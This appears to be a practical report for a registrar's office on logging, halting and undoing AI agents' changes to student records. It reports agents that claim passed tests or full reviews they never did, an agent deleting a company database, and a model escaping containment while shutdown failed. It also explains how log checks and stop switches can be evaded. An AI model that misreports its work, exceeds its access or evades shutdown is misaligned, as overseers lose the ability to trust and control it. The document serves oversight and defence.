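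The reports that agents write about their own work are a poor substitute for a log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of 5,115 real programming sessions. On average, the final report mentioned about one action in eleven. That is partly unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But when an agent had departed from its original plan, its report also tended to be closer to that plan than its actions had been. In one case the agent reported that all tests had passed, although the log showed no test run.

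Agents also overstate how much they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in 1,140 runs in which agents had to review sets of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The tasks were long file reviews, so the rate for short withdrawal cases may be much lower. Still, if a registrar's agent reports checking all 40 requests in the mailbox, the office should count the reads in the log.

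An agent's reasons are even harder to verify, because no tool call shows why it acted. Smyth and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models' step-by-step explanations omitted what had actually influenced the answer. Asking the model later doesn't help much, because it has only the text someone gives it and so produces a new guess, which may sound convincing. The office can keep any explanation the agent gave at the time, marked as the agent's own statement, but it will usually learn more by comparing the input with the call. For example, if the form names a statistics course and the call withdraws the student from the university, the office can see the mistake without an explanation.

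The software around the model can also leave events out of the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the records of several coding agents with a separate record kept outside each agent's software. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the widely used SWE-agent saved a record that omitted tool calls the model had made. When the model sent several calls at once, for example, the software rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. A registrar would want to see such refusals, but nothing in the saved records showed that they were missing.

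Dai and colleagues also used a language model to read the code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A university should therefore not rely on the log that comes with its agent toolkit. The gateway in front of the student information system is a better place for the log, especially if a different team runs the gateway.

### What a hash chain can show

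A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. The software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's own text and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry 2 = hash(fingerprint of entry 1, text of entry 2)

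The fingerprints in this example are invented and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the status of student 20417 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Set the status to "withdrawn" from 3 March | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Sent the confirmation letter | b940 | 2fd8 |

Suppose someone later changes the date in entry 2 to 10 March. A program that checks the chain recomputes the fingerprint of entry 2, gets 61aa instead of b940, and reports a break. If the forger also replaces b940 with 61aa, the break moves to entry 3, which still contains b940. Deleting entry 2 or swapping entries 2 and 3 breaks the chain too.

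A forger who controls the whole log can get round this check by recomputing every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards. The forged chain no longer ends in 2fd8, but this reveals the forgery only if someone else has kept the original final fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access, lets operators copy the latest fingerprint to outside storage that allows no changes. A registrar's office could send that fingerprint to the university's internal auditors every evening.

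Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without entry 3. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents in genetics, therefore has its checker compare the log with a final fingerprint and an entry count kept elsewhere.

The end of a log can also disappear by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, set a database to confirm new entries before it had saved them to disk, then crashed it. In five runs the database lost seven entries that it had confirmed, and every chain still passed the check.

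A hash chain also cannot reveal that the software failed to log an action or logged it falsely. Dai and colleagues made a coding agent's software omit a reply from its log in 14 runs and record an invented sentence in another 14. The software's hash chain passed the check all 28 times because nobody had changed the log after the software wrote it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for agents, states that completeness is not one of its goals.

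### How entries get lost

The gateway can prevent some losses by saving a log entry before it lets the call go ahead. Shaw crashed, froze and disconnected parts of a system that works this way, in 70 runs with about 156,000 requests. Every decision that reached the agent's software was in the log. If the system couldn't save an entry, it gave no decision.

When the log isn't working, the agent's software must refuse the call, but whether it does depends on a setting. By default, the product Shaw tested runs the call and notes the gap. A registrar should choose the setting that refuses calls that change records, since a withdrawal, for example, can wait until the log is working again.

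Saving the entry first means the log can contain actions that never happened. In Shaw's tests, 3.6% of decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting for them, so an entry that reads "allowed" doesn't prove that the student's status changed. The sample entry therefore gets its result from a follow-up entry, which the gateway writes once the student information system has replied.

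Logs can lose entries even when nothing crashes. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, had several processes write to the same log file at once:

| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Some of the surviving lines were broken, and the program that read the log skipped them without a warning. The same system had logged everything when actions ran one after another, so a simple trial would have missed the problem. A registrar's office is likely to run several copies of its agent at once just before a deadline, when there are the most cases to trace.

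These percentages describe one program on one computer, and a log in a proper database may never have the fault. Jing fixed it by using a lock that lets only one process write at a time and by saving each entry to disk immediately. No entries were lost after that, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. The extra time hardly matters in a registrar's office, where 600 withdrawals in a day, with five calls each, come to 3,000 calls. Shaw's system, which also uses a lock, typically handled 58 decisions a second on a laptop.

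Log entries can also be lost between the agent and the log's storage. Theodoro replayed agents' recorded sessions in runs of about two minutes, shutting down the programs that forward log entries for 15 to 45 seconds. On average, 6.8% of the actions were missing from all three records kept. Such long outages are unusual, so the figure doesn't predict typical losses, but it shows that a single failure can cause two logs to miss the same action.

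### Comparing the log with the database

The most reliable check is to compare the agent's log with a record that neither the agent nor its software writes. For changes, the natural choice is the student information system's own change log, if the university has switched it on. Zhao recommends comparing the two in both directions. Looking up each logged change in the database exposes entries for things that never happened, and looking up each database change in the agent's log exposes missing entries. Suppose the comparison for one day gives these results:

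| Where the change appears | Number | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Both logs | 119 | The entry is accurate |
| Agent's log only | 1 | The entry is false, or the gateway logged a result that the database later lost |
| Database only | 4 | The log lost an entry, the agent bypassed the gateway, or someone else used its account |

The totals, 120 and 123, differ by only three, although five changes need an explanation. The office therefore has to match individual entries instead of comparing totals. It should match them by a reference number that both systems store. Theodoro found that matching entries by the effects they record can pair two different actions that had the same effect, which hides a missing entry.

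Dai and colleagues tested such a comparison by altering one item in each of 66 agent records and checking the records, under rules fixed in advance, against the separate one kept outside the agent's software. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Panels of three people who only read the records did far worse, spotting 37% of the alterations in another set of 115 altered records and wrongly suspecting 10% of the originals.

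Whether the second record catches an error also depends on what it covers. In another of the team's tests, the agent's software changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it. A record of the text sent to the model contained the same false result, but a separate record of the programs that had run exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. For a registrar, the equivalent is checking the database itself, because a copy of the agent's conversation may repeat the agent's mistake.

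But a change log doesn't record reads, so it can't show that an agent opened a disability file without logging it. Some student information systems keep a separate access log that would show this. If there is no such log, the university can record the text sent to the model, because anything the agent reads has to reach the model as text. Dai and colleagues checked their own record of this traffic against the model supplier's stored copies, and all 708 calls to the model matched exactly. Such a record is full of personal data, so the university needs strict limits on who can read it and how long it is kept.

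The comparison also determines what a registrar can truthfully claim. Suppose the registrar claims that a clerk approved every withdrawal in March. By Zhao's rules, one withdrawal without a logged approval disproves this, as long as the approval log is complete for that period. To confirm the claim, the registrar must match every withdrawal in the database to an approval. If the system has lost an hour of approval records, the claim can be neither confirmed nor disproved for the withdrawals in that hour, and it would be wrong to report them as violations.

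### Numbered entries and estimates

An easier check is to number the entries. If the log jumps from 48,213 to 48,215, an entry is missing. The gateway has to assign the number when the call arrives, because if the log numbers entries only as it saves them, a lost entry leaves no gap. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, puts a separate counter on each route by which an agent can act, and acknowledges that this doesn't cover routes nobody watches.

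In Theodoro's simulations, estimates from numbered entries were reliable when entries disappeared one at a time. They failed when 12 in a row disappeared or when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway. If the last entries of the day are missing, there is no later number to reveal the gap, so the gateway should also report its last number to another system.

Numbering log entries is also little use if one call changes many records. In one of Theodoro's studies, an agent carried out 86% of its actions through a tool that runs a list of operations in one call, and the logs showed each list as a single entry. If an agent used such a tool to wrongly mark 900 returning students as "left", one numbered entry could cover all 900 errors. The log should have a separate entry for each student.

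If no complete record exists, the overlap between two incomplete ones can provide an estimate. Biologists count animals in a similar way, by catching some, marking them and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. Suppose 90 changes appear both in the agent's log and in the current state of the database. Another 10 appear only in the log, because someone has since overwritten them, and 18 appear only in the database. The estimated number of changes missing from both is:

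(10 × 18) ÷ 90 = 2

Theodoro tested a version of this method on the runs with outages. Its 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%), or 90% if a further 23 runs with timing or equipment faults are counted as failures. When the estimate used only the two activity logs, without the final state of the data, the range contained the true number in only 10 runs, because the same outage had damaged both logs.

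The method assumes that an action missing from the log is as likely to show in the database as any other action. In one simulation, actions that left no lasting trace in the data were missing from the logs 20% more often than assumed. The range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, and nothing in the result indicated a problem. An office with a working change log would do better to count the missing entries instead.

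### Planting test actions

An office can also test its log by having the agent perform known actions. Staff create a few synthetic students and have the agent read their records, change their status and request a file that the gateway should refuse. They then check that every action appears in the log with the right details. This covers reads and refusals, which a comparison with the change log leaves out. The tests need to run on the live system because a test copy may have different logging settings. The university therefore has to keep the synthetic students out of its letters, bills and statistics.

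The smaller the loss the office wants to detect, the more actions it needs to plant. If a log loses 1% of its entries at random, an office that plants 300 actions has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At the 9.66% loss that Jing measured with two writers, 30 planted actions give about the same chance. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the office should spread the planted actions over several weeks and include the busiest hours.

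The comparison program also needs testing, because a faulty one may report that everything matches. Shaw included a deliberately weakened system that was certain to lose entries and confirmed that the checking program detected the losses. A registrar's office can run a similar test by deleting a few entries from a copy of the log and running the comparison on it.

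## How can an agent be stopped in the middle of its work?

If a clerk compares the action log with the database and finds a series of wrong withdrawals, the agent is probably still working. The office then needs a halt, which means stopping the agent and revoking its access. A halt, often called a "kill switch", takes four separate actions. If the office performs only one of them, records may still be changing an hour later.

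### Four acts behind one switch

| Act | What it prevents | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| End the model's run | New tool calls from this agent | Calls already sent, other agents, scheduled jobs |
| Withdraw its credentials | New calls with those credentials | Jobs that other systems have already accepted |
| Cancel queued work | Updates and letters waiting to run | Work that has already started |
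| Block its writes at the system of record | Further changes to that database | Emails, and changes in other systems |

Suppose the registrar ends the withdrawal agent's run after it has asked the finance agent to recalculate 40 students' fees and scheduled their confirmation letters for six o'clock. The screen shows that the withdrawal agent has stopped, but the finance agent still recalculates the fees and the letters still go out at six. The withdrawal agent's token for the student information system also remains valid, so another copy of the program could keep using it.

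Even the stop functions built into agent software can fail. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested pausing, cancelling and timeouts in six widely used toolkits, including LangGraph and OpenAI's. None reliably prevented further actions. For example, a tool running alongside the main program could finish its change after the software had reported the run as cancelled. In five toolkits, a pause for approval delayed one action but let another from the same step go ahead.

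Khan's basic tests used small programs without a language model, so they show that the faults exist but not how often they occur. When real models ran the software, an action still went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear.

Cancelling queued work is often only a request. Under the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a standard for communication between agents, a system may accept a cancellation and still complete the work (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*). In their small set of tests, a job already scheduled still took effect in both runs that relied on cancellation. It also took effect in a run that withdrew the agent's authority without adding a block at the receiving system. When the researchers withdrew the authority and added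 the block, the receiving system refused the job.

Blocking changes at the student information system is the most dependable of the four acts, because every enrolment change has to pass through that system, whichever agent or queue it comes from. The system must check for a block both when it accepts a job and when it makes the change, and the mail server needs its own block.

### Stopping one agent among several

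The finance agent may also work for the aid office, so halting it could delay payments unrelated to withdrawals. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared broad and narrow halts in a smart home run by several agents. One agent issued a faulty schedule, and an assistant that read it began sending wrong commands to a lamp.

When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, blocking the schedule at its source still let another 13 wrong commands reach the lamp, the same number as with no halt. Blocking commands to every device protected the lamp but also disabled an unrelated agent. Airlock, the team's own system, records what each agent has read, so it could stop just the work that depended on the schedule. No wrong commands got through after the alert, and the unrelated agent carried out all ten of its commands.

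Airlock needs both an alert that identifies the true source of the fault and software that monitors everything the agents pass to each other. An office without such software can halt more work than necessary at first, then release the work that proves sound. Airlock's more selective mode also halts work first and releases it later. Most withdrawals can wait a few hours, so a broad halt causes a registrar few problems, but aid payments may be more urgent.

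### Expiring tokens and live checks

Withdrawing a credential has no effect until the withdrawal reaches the student information system. Many tokens carry a signature and an expiry time that the system can check without contacting the token server. If the registrar revokes such a token at the server, the student information system will keep accepting it until it expires.

With a live check, known as introspection in the OAuth standards, the system confirms with the token server at each call that the token is still valid, so the agent's next call after revocation fails. This adds one request per call, which is trivial at 3,000 calls on a busy day, but it makes the office dependent on the token server. If that server goes down, the gateway must refuse calls, because otherwise revoking a token would not stop the agent during the outage. Short-lived tokens are a useful second safeguard, since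 they expire even if the live check fails.

Revoking an agent's OAuth token may leave others active, because a revocation request names a single token and the agent may already have used that token to obtain more for other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, would make revocation cancel every credential derived from the original. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires a permission that one agent hands to another to expire no later than the original. Neither measure recalls a request that another system has already accepted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that preventing such a request from taking effect requires the cooperation of the system carrying it out.

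A live check also takes longer to stop an agent if the software reuses a stored answer for a while. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Each time a job requests more text from a model, software checks whether the job still has permission. The delay comes from stored answers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Control Room fails, the output stops.

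OpenAI runs its models on its own computers, so it can cut off their output directly. Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, while the public services that a university would buy run on a different architecture. A university usually rents its model but controls access to its student database, so the best place for it to stop an agent is at the gateway to that database. Stopping a model's output also does not affect tool calls the model has already made.

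### How many records change before the agent stops?

The damage from a faulty batch depends on the agent's speed and on two delays:

records affected = rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

Suppose an agent is updating the fee status of all 30,000 students at two records a second and gets every one wrong.

| Control | Time to notice | Time to stop | Records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token valid for another hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 8,400 |
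| Live check with stored answers | 10 minutes | 35 seconds | 1,270 |
| Live check | 10 minutes | 5 seconds | 1,210 |
| Live check and faster detection | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 250 |
| Cap of 50 records before review | Not needed | Not needed | 50 |

Replacing the hour-long token with a five-second live check prevents changes to 7,190 records. Of the remaining 1,210 changes, the agent makes 1,200 before anyone notices, so an instant switch would prevent only ten more. Noticing after two minutes instead of ten would prevent 960.

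A cap can stop the agent even if nobody has noticed a problem. The gateway pauses the agent after 50 records until a clerk has checked them. It must count records instead of calls, because one call can change hundreds of records. It must also keep a single count for all copies of the agent, or eight copies could change 400 records before the cap stopped them. Reviewing every batch of 50 would mean 600 reviews for the whole job, and clerks would soon stop reading the records. The office could instead raise the cap to 500 after a clean first batch, and then to 5,000.

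The cap limits the damage to 50 records only if the clerk finds the fault in those 50. In the earlier spreadsheet example, 900 of 3,000 students had a blank cell, so a batch of 50 would contain about 15 errors. If only 1% of the records were wrong, the first 50 would have a 61% chance of containing no errors (0.99⁵⁰). The agent should take the records in random order, because a list sorted by programme might put all the errors near the end.

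A stop switch doesn't help when a single call does the damage. In one incident, an agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. A cap on the number of records doesn't help either if the gateway can't determine beforehand how many a call will affect. The office has to leave such calls out of the agent's scope or require approval for them.

### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Software can notice some signs of trouble faster than a clerk can, including an unusual number of changes per minute, a burst of refused requests, and database changes that are missing from the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also lists leaked credentials, detected prompt injection, and a change of model or instructions as reasons to revoke an agent's access.

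False alarms stop useful work. A check that wrongly flags one call in a thousand would halt the agent about three times on a day with 3,000 calls. The office could instead have each alarm hold only the case that triggered it, and halt the whole agent if three alarms occur within ten minutes. If false alarms occur at random over an eight-hour day, they would halt the whole agent about once in 180 such days. In practice they will probably cluster, for instance after someone redesigns the withdrawal form.

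The office also has to decide whether the agent keeps working while someone investigates an alert. At OpenAI, the process stops if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. An alert that nobody answers therefore still leads to a halt. But an agent making two changes a second would change 3,600 records in half an hour, so a registrar should pause the work first and investigate afterwards.

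An automatic halt can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a September 2026 case at OpenAI in which monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An agent changing two records a second would make another 18,000 changes in that time. Whoever acknowledges an alert should therefore check that the changes have stopped.

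### What a halt leaves half done

If the agent is halted after the third step of a withdrawal, the student information system shows that the student has left, but the finance system still charges full fees. If it is halted one step later, the fees are right but nobody has told the student. The agent may also have left the record locked, so a clerk can't correct it until the lock expires or an administrator removes it.

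For planned maintenance, the gateway can let the agent finish its current case and refuse the next one. This avoids half-finished cases, but an agent that is misreading requests would complete one more wrong withdrawal. When the agent is at fault, the office should stop it at once and have a clerk deal with the unfinished case.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, sets out what an agent should do when ordered to stop: make no further changes, hold or cancel pending operations, save its position, report its status, and wait for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the order but keeps working fails the test. In a registrar's office, the gateway should enforce the stop, because a faulty agent may ignore the order.

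The agent's saved position in its task has to be stored outside the program that stops. In the tests in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), agents that lost their working state could recover only if a copy survived elsewhere. The action log can help, because the registrar can search it for withdrawals with fewer than five confirmed calls to find students whose withdrawals are unfinished.

Some of the agent's calls will have no recorded result. Zhu and Wang classify a halt as "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and never treat a timeout as proof that the work has stopped. A clerk has to check each uncertain case in both the student and finance systems before anyone repairs it.

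New requests keep arriving while the agent is stopped. The 1,500 withdrawals from the university come to about six per working day, which clerks can process by hand. Before the course-withdrawal deadline, 600 requests a day at five minutes each would take 50 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about seven full-time staff. An office with fewer staff could record when each request arrived and use that date for the withdrawal, so that no student misses the deadline because of the halt. The clerks also need their own access to the screens for processing withdrawals and enough recent practice to use them.

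### Who may order a halt, and how to practise one

Stanford University requires that an agent's operational owner or the information security office can revoke the agent's identity in a single action. The agent must also have a kill switch, which Stanford defines as a mechanism that immediately halts the agent and releases its permissions. The kill switch must be tested and put on file before the agent goes into operation. This definition doesn't clearly cover jobs waiting in another system's queue. Revoking the identity is also awkward when an agent uses a clerk's own login, because it locks out the clerk too.

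A registrar should let any clerk on duty suspend the agent without asking permission. A mistaken halt loses a few hours' work, but the agent could get 1,200 more records wrong in the ten minutes it takes to find a manager. The owner should decide when to restart. For overnight batches, the office needs either an authorised person on call or a cap that holds the work until morning.

Suspending an agent should not delete its identity or its logs, which investigators will need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore separates "suspended" from "retired" and treats neither as deletion.

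When the agent restarts, its information may be out of date. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user changed the request partway through. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. It is safer to begin each unfinished case again from the current record, with a new token and a new approval.

Staff can run a halt drill on the live system using synthetic student records. They stop the agent in the middle of a batch and measure the time from the stop order to the last change in the database's own change log, since the agent's software may report a cancellation too early. They also check that the finance agent drops its part of the work, that a letter scheduled for later isn't sent, and that the old token no longer works. In a test copy of the system, they can disconnect the token server to see whether the gateway refuses calls.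 The office should repeat the drill whenever the agent gains a new tool, because the new tool may add a route that the earlier drill didn't cover.

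## Which changes to records can be undone, and how?

Halting an agent prevents new errors but doesn't repair existing ones. An action is reversible if the office can restore the earlier state, compensable if it can only offset the effect with a new action, and irreversible if it can do neither. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines the same classes for agents in general and adds a fourth for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. Its examples include creating a file (reversible), sending an email (compensable) and settling a payment (irreversible).

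| Action in a registrar's office | Class | How the office can undo or offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Reversible | Delete the draft |
| Change an enrolment status | Reversible until another office acts on it | Set the old status again |
| Post a fee | Compensable | Post an opposite entry |
| Send a letter to the student | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Report a departure to a government agency | Compensable if the agency accepts corrections | File a correction |
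| Release a transcript to an outside address | Irreversible | Ask the recipient to delete it, with no way to check |
| Delete a file permanently | Irreversible | Nothing, unless another copy exists |

A more capable model doesn't make an action more reversible. Zhai and colleagues point out that no planner can unsend an email that has arrived. An office that wants fewer irreversible actions has to either change the agent's tools, for example by adding a way to cancel a request, or move the irreversible step to the end of the process.

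### How a wrong withdrawal spreads

Suppose the agent withdraws student 20417 from the university on Tuesday 3 March, although the student only wanted to drop statistics. The student skims the confirmation letter and assumes it is about dropping statistics. Other offices' systems copy the new status overnight, and nobody notices the mistake until the following Monday.

| Day | Effect | Repair | Result |
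|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | The status changes to "withdrawn" | Set it back to "enrolled" | Restored |
| Tuesday | The finance system takes $1,500 off the term's fees | Post an opposite entry | Offset |
| Tuesday | A letter confirms the withdrawal | Send a correction | Offset |
| Wednesday | The aid office cancels a $2,000 payment due on Friday | Pay it late | Offset, but the student was short of money for days |
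| Thursday | The housing office promises the student's room to someone else | Offer another room | Offset |
| Friday | The international office reports the departure to the immigration authority | File a correction | Offset if the authority accepts it |
| Monday | The student's card doesn't open the laboratory, and the student misses a session | None | Permanent |

The registrar could have undone everything with one edit in one system right after the status change on Tuesday. By Monday, five offices have to make six repairs, and the university still can't give the student the session they missed.

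The agent caused only Tuesday's three effects. The other offices then acted on the status, as they should, so the agent's log contains none of their actions. To find those actions, the registrar needs a list of every system that receives enrolment statuses and what each one does when a student leaves. The office should draw up that list before it switches the agent on, because staff will otherwise have to compile it while the immigration authority is processing the report.

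### Repairing the student's record

In a versioned database, each change adds a new version of the record and keeps the old one. A clerk undoes the withdrawal by adding a third version:

| Version | Status | Applies from | Recorded on | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enrolled | 22 September | 22 September | Clerk 12 |
| 2 | Withdrawn | 3 March | 3 March | Withdrawal agent |
| 3 | Enrolled | 3 March | 9 March | Clerk 31 |

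The record needs both dates. If version 3 applied only from 9 March, the student would appear to have been away for six days, which could cause new problems with aid or a visa. The "recorded on" date shows why the aid office cancelled the payment on Wednesday, when the student was still listed as "withdrawn".

With soft deletion, the database marks a record as deleted and hides it. A clerk can restore the record by removing the mark, until a scheduled clean-up erases the data permanently. An agent that needs to delete records should be able to set the mark but not run the clean-up. The university still holds the data until the clean-up runs, which is a drawback if it has a duty to erase them.

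A backup is a copy of the whole database at one moment. Restoring the backup from the night of 2 March would remove the wrong withdrawal, along with everything entered since. If staff make 400 changes a day, correcting one student's record this way after four working days would erase about 1,600 changes. That might be worth it if the agent had destroyed most of the database. For a single student, staff can load the backup into a separate database, look up the old values and enter them again in the current one.

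Restoring a copy also doesn't recover anything the copy didn't cover. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared ways of recovering from prepared failures in which an agent had damaged a set of files, running 15 trials of each method. Restoring the files with Git, the standard version-control tool for software, left a median of 73 differences from the original state, and the work could not resume in any trial. A more thorough clean-up worked in 12 trials but did not restore changed file permissions. The team's own system, Cordon, tracks all the agent's changes within a task and passed all 15 trials. At a university, a restored copy is likely to miss the laboratory's card system in the same way, because restoring the enrolment record may not reactivate the card.

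Selective undo reverses one change and keeps the later ones. Suppose a clerk edited the student's record on Thursday, entering a new address and moving the leaving date to 5 March. A simple rule is to restore a field only if it still contains what the agent wrote:

| Field | Before the agent | Agent wrote | Now | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enrolled | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Restore "enrolled" |
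| Leaving date | None | 3 March | 5 March | Ask a clerk |
| Address | 4 Mill Lane | No change | 9 Park Road | Leave the new address |

Restoring the whole earlier version would have erased the new address. But the rule leaves the record inconsistent until the clerk replies, showing an enrolled student with a leaving date. The software should change neither the status nor the leaving date until a clerk has looked at both.

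Comparing values can also miss a later decision. Suppose the student did ask to leave on Friday, and a clerk opened the record, saw "withdrawn" and confirmed it. The field would still contain what the agent wrote, so an automatic undo would re-enrol a student who wanted to leave. The undo program therefore also has to check the change log for later edits and confirmations.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system for agents that work through a screen. If a colleague has changed the same item in the meantime, TaskVM marks the conflict and asks the user to settle it. Before a rollback, it lists the steps it would restore and flags the effects it can't offset automatically. TaskVM succeeded in 4 of the 6 trials that called for restoring an earlier state, while two comparison agents with no restore function failed in all of theirs (3 and 5 trials). These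 samples are small. In a separate study, 37 people used both TaskVM and a chat interface. The outcomes were identical, but people felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM. This is a caution for registrars, because a good undo screen can raise users' confidence without improving the undo.

Fees need a different method, because each entry builds on the balance before it. If the student owed $4,000, the agent's withdrawal reduced this to $2,500, and the student then paid $500, the balance would be $2,000. Restoring the old balance of $4,000 would erase the student's payment. Posting an opposite entry of $1,500 would give the correct balance of $3,500.

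*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between changes that replace a value and changes that build on it. The CoAgent system coordinates agents that work on the same data at once, and fixes their order at the start. If a change arrives too late for its place in that order, CoAgent can undo the changes that should have come after it, newest first, then apply the late one and redo the others. The team tested ten pairs of conflicting tasks, ten times each. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended with correct data. With CoAgent, the results were correct about 5% less often than when the agents took turns, but the work finished 1.4 times as fast. CoAgent covers only changes made through its own tools, so it would not detect a clerk's edit in the student information system.

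### Reversing several steps

Within one database, software can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. A withdrawal involves several systems and may take days, and nobody can lock all those records for that long. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas as an alternative for long jobs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a saga as a job divided into small transactions, each paired with a compensating action. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order.

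| Step of the withdrawal | Compensating action | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Set the status to "withdrawn" | Set the earlier status | The earlier status and its dates |
| Take $1,500 off the fees | Charge $1,500 | The amount and the entry number |
| Send the confirmation letter | Send a correction | The letter and the address it went to |

Undoing changes in reverse order is a sensible default because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a folder and puts a form in it, the form has to be removed before the folder. But reverse order works badly for the withdrawal. The correction letter would go out first, with a balance that the finance office hadn't yet corrected. The status would be corrected last, so the housing system might copy "withdrawn" again overnight and cancel a contract that staff had just reinstated. The registrar should correct the status first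 and the immigration report straight after it, then confirm the details to the student once the other offices have finished.

Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, adds compensation to existing agent software. It logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then searches for another tool that could do the same job. If that fails too, it works back through the log and runs the compensating action for each completed call. Ordinary code controls this process, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of its actions. Developers can name the compensating tool for each action, and RAC uses a language model to find one if they haven't.

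In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, one at a time. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. A standard agent failed in all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. With RAC, it succeeded in two of three. In a repeat with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three times, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily make recovery more reliable.

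The researchers also tested RAC on a benchmark of customer-service tasks in three industries. Agents with RAC succeeded in 97% to 100% of tasks, compared with 45% to 90% for the standard agent. A task could also count as a success if the agent handed the case to a person and left no unwanted effects.

SagaLLM is an older system that plans the whole job in advance, and Perera and colleagues had to fix it before it would run. It did about as well as RAC on the customer-service tasks but struggled when something unexpected happened. In one test without a limit on its planning, SagaLLM ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. If each had been a correction letter, the letters would have done more harm than the original error. An undo program therefore needs a limit on the number of records it can change, just as the agent does.

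Several features of RAC would cause problems in a registrar's office:

- RAC starts when a call fails or a check set up by the developer finds a fault. In the wrong withdrawal every call succeeds, so a person would probably have to start the rollback.
- Its log contains only the agent's own calls, so it would not compensate for the decisions of the aid, housing and international offices.
- If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. After a mistaken transcript release, it could report a complete rollback although a stranger still had the transcript. Every tool that changes or sends something should have either a compensating action or a label that marks it as irreversible.
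- In the published procedure, a failed compensating action ends the rollback with an error report. A registrar would want the independent repairs to continue and a clerk to take over the failed one.

The office also has to decide how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues tested this in 1,008 runs of simulated tasks, such as planning an event, in which the user changed the request partway through. Their method goes back to the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, and keeps the work before it. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as starting again from scratch (3.17), but discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions, compared with 11.41 for starting again. An agent that carried on with the new request scored 2.78. A registrar can't copy the method exactly, because it ignores reversible actions when choosing the starting point. In the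 withdrawal, it would start at the fee change and leave the wrong status for the agent to fix later. The repair should start at the first wrong change of any kind.

### Preparing the undo before the agent acts

Some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. Once an agent has overwritten a leaving date, for example, the record no longer shows the old one. Lyu and colleagues therefore build each CoAgent tool in three parts. The first saves whatever the reversal will need, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. A tool that deletes a database first copies its structure and all its rows. In a test with 71 cloud-management tasks, a separate agent built such tools as they were needed, and all 12 tools that changed anything had a working reversal.

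CoAgent deletes the saved information when the agent's session ends, because it only has to resolve conflicts between agents working at the same time. In the withdrawal example, this deletion would come six days too early. A registrar has to keep the old values for at least as long as errors usually take to surface. The "values before" field in the action log can do this for simple fields, but larger items, such as a housing contract, need a saved copy.

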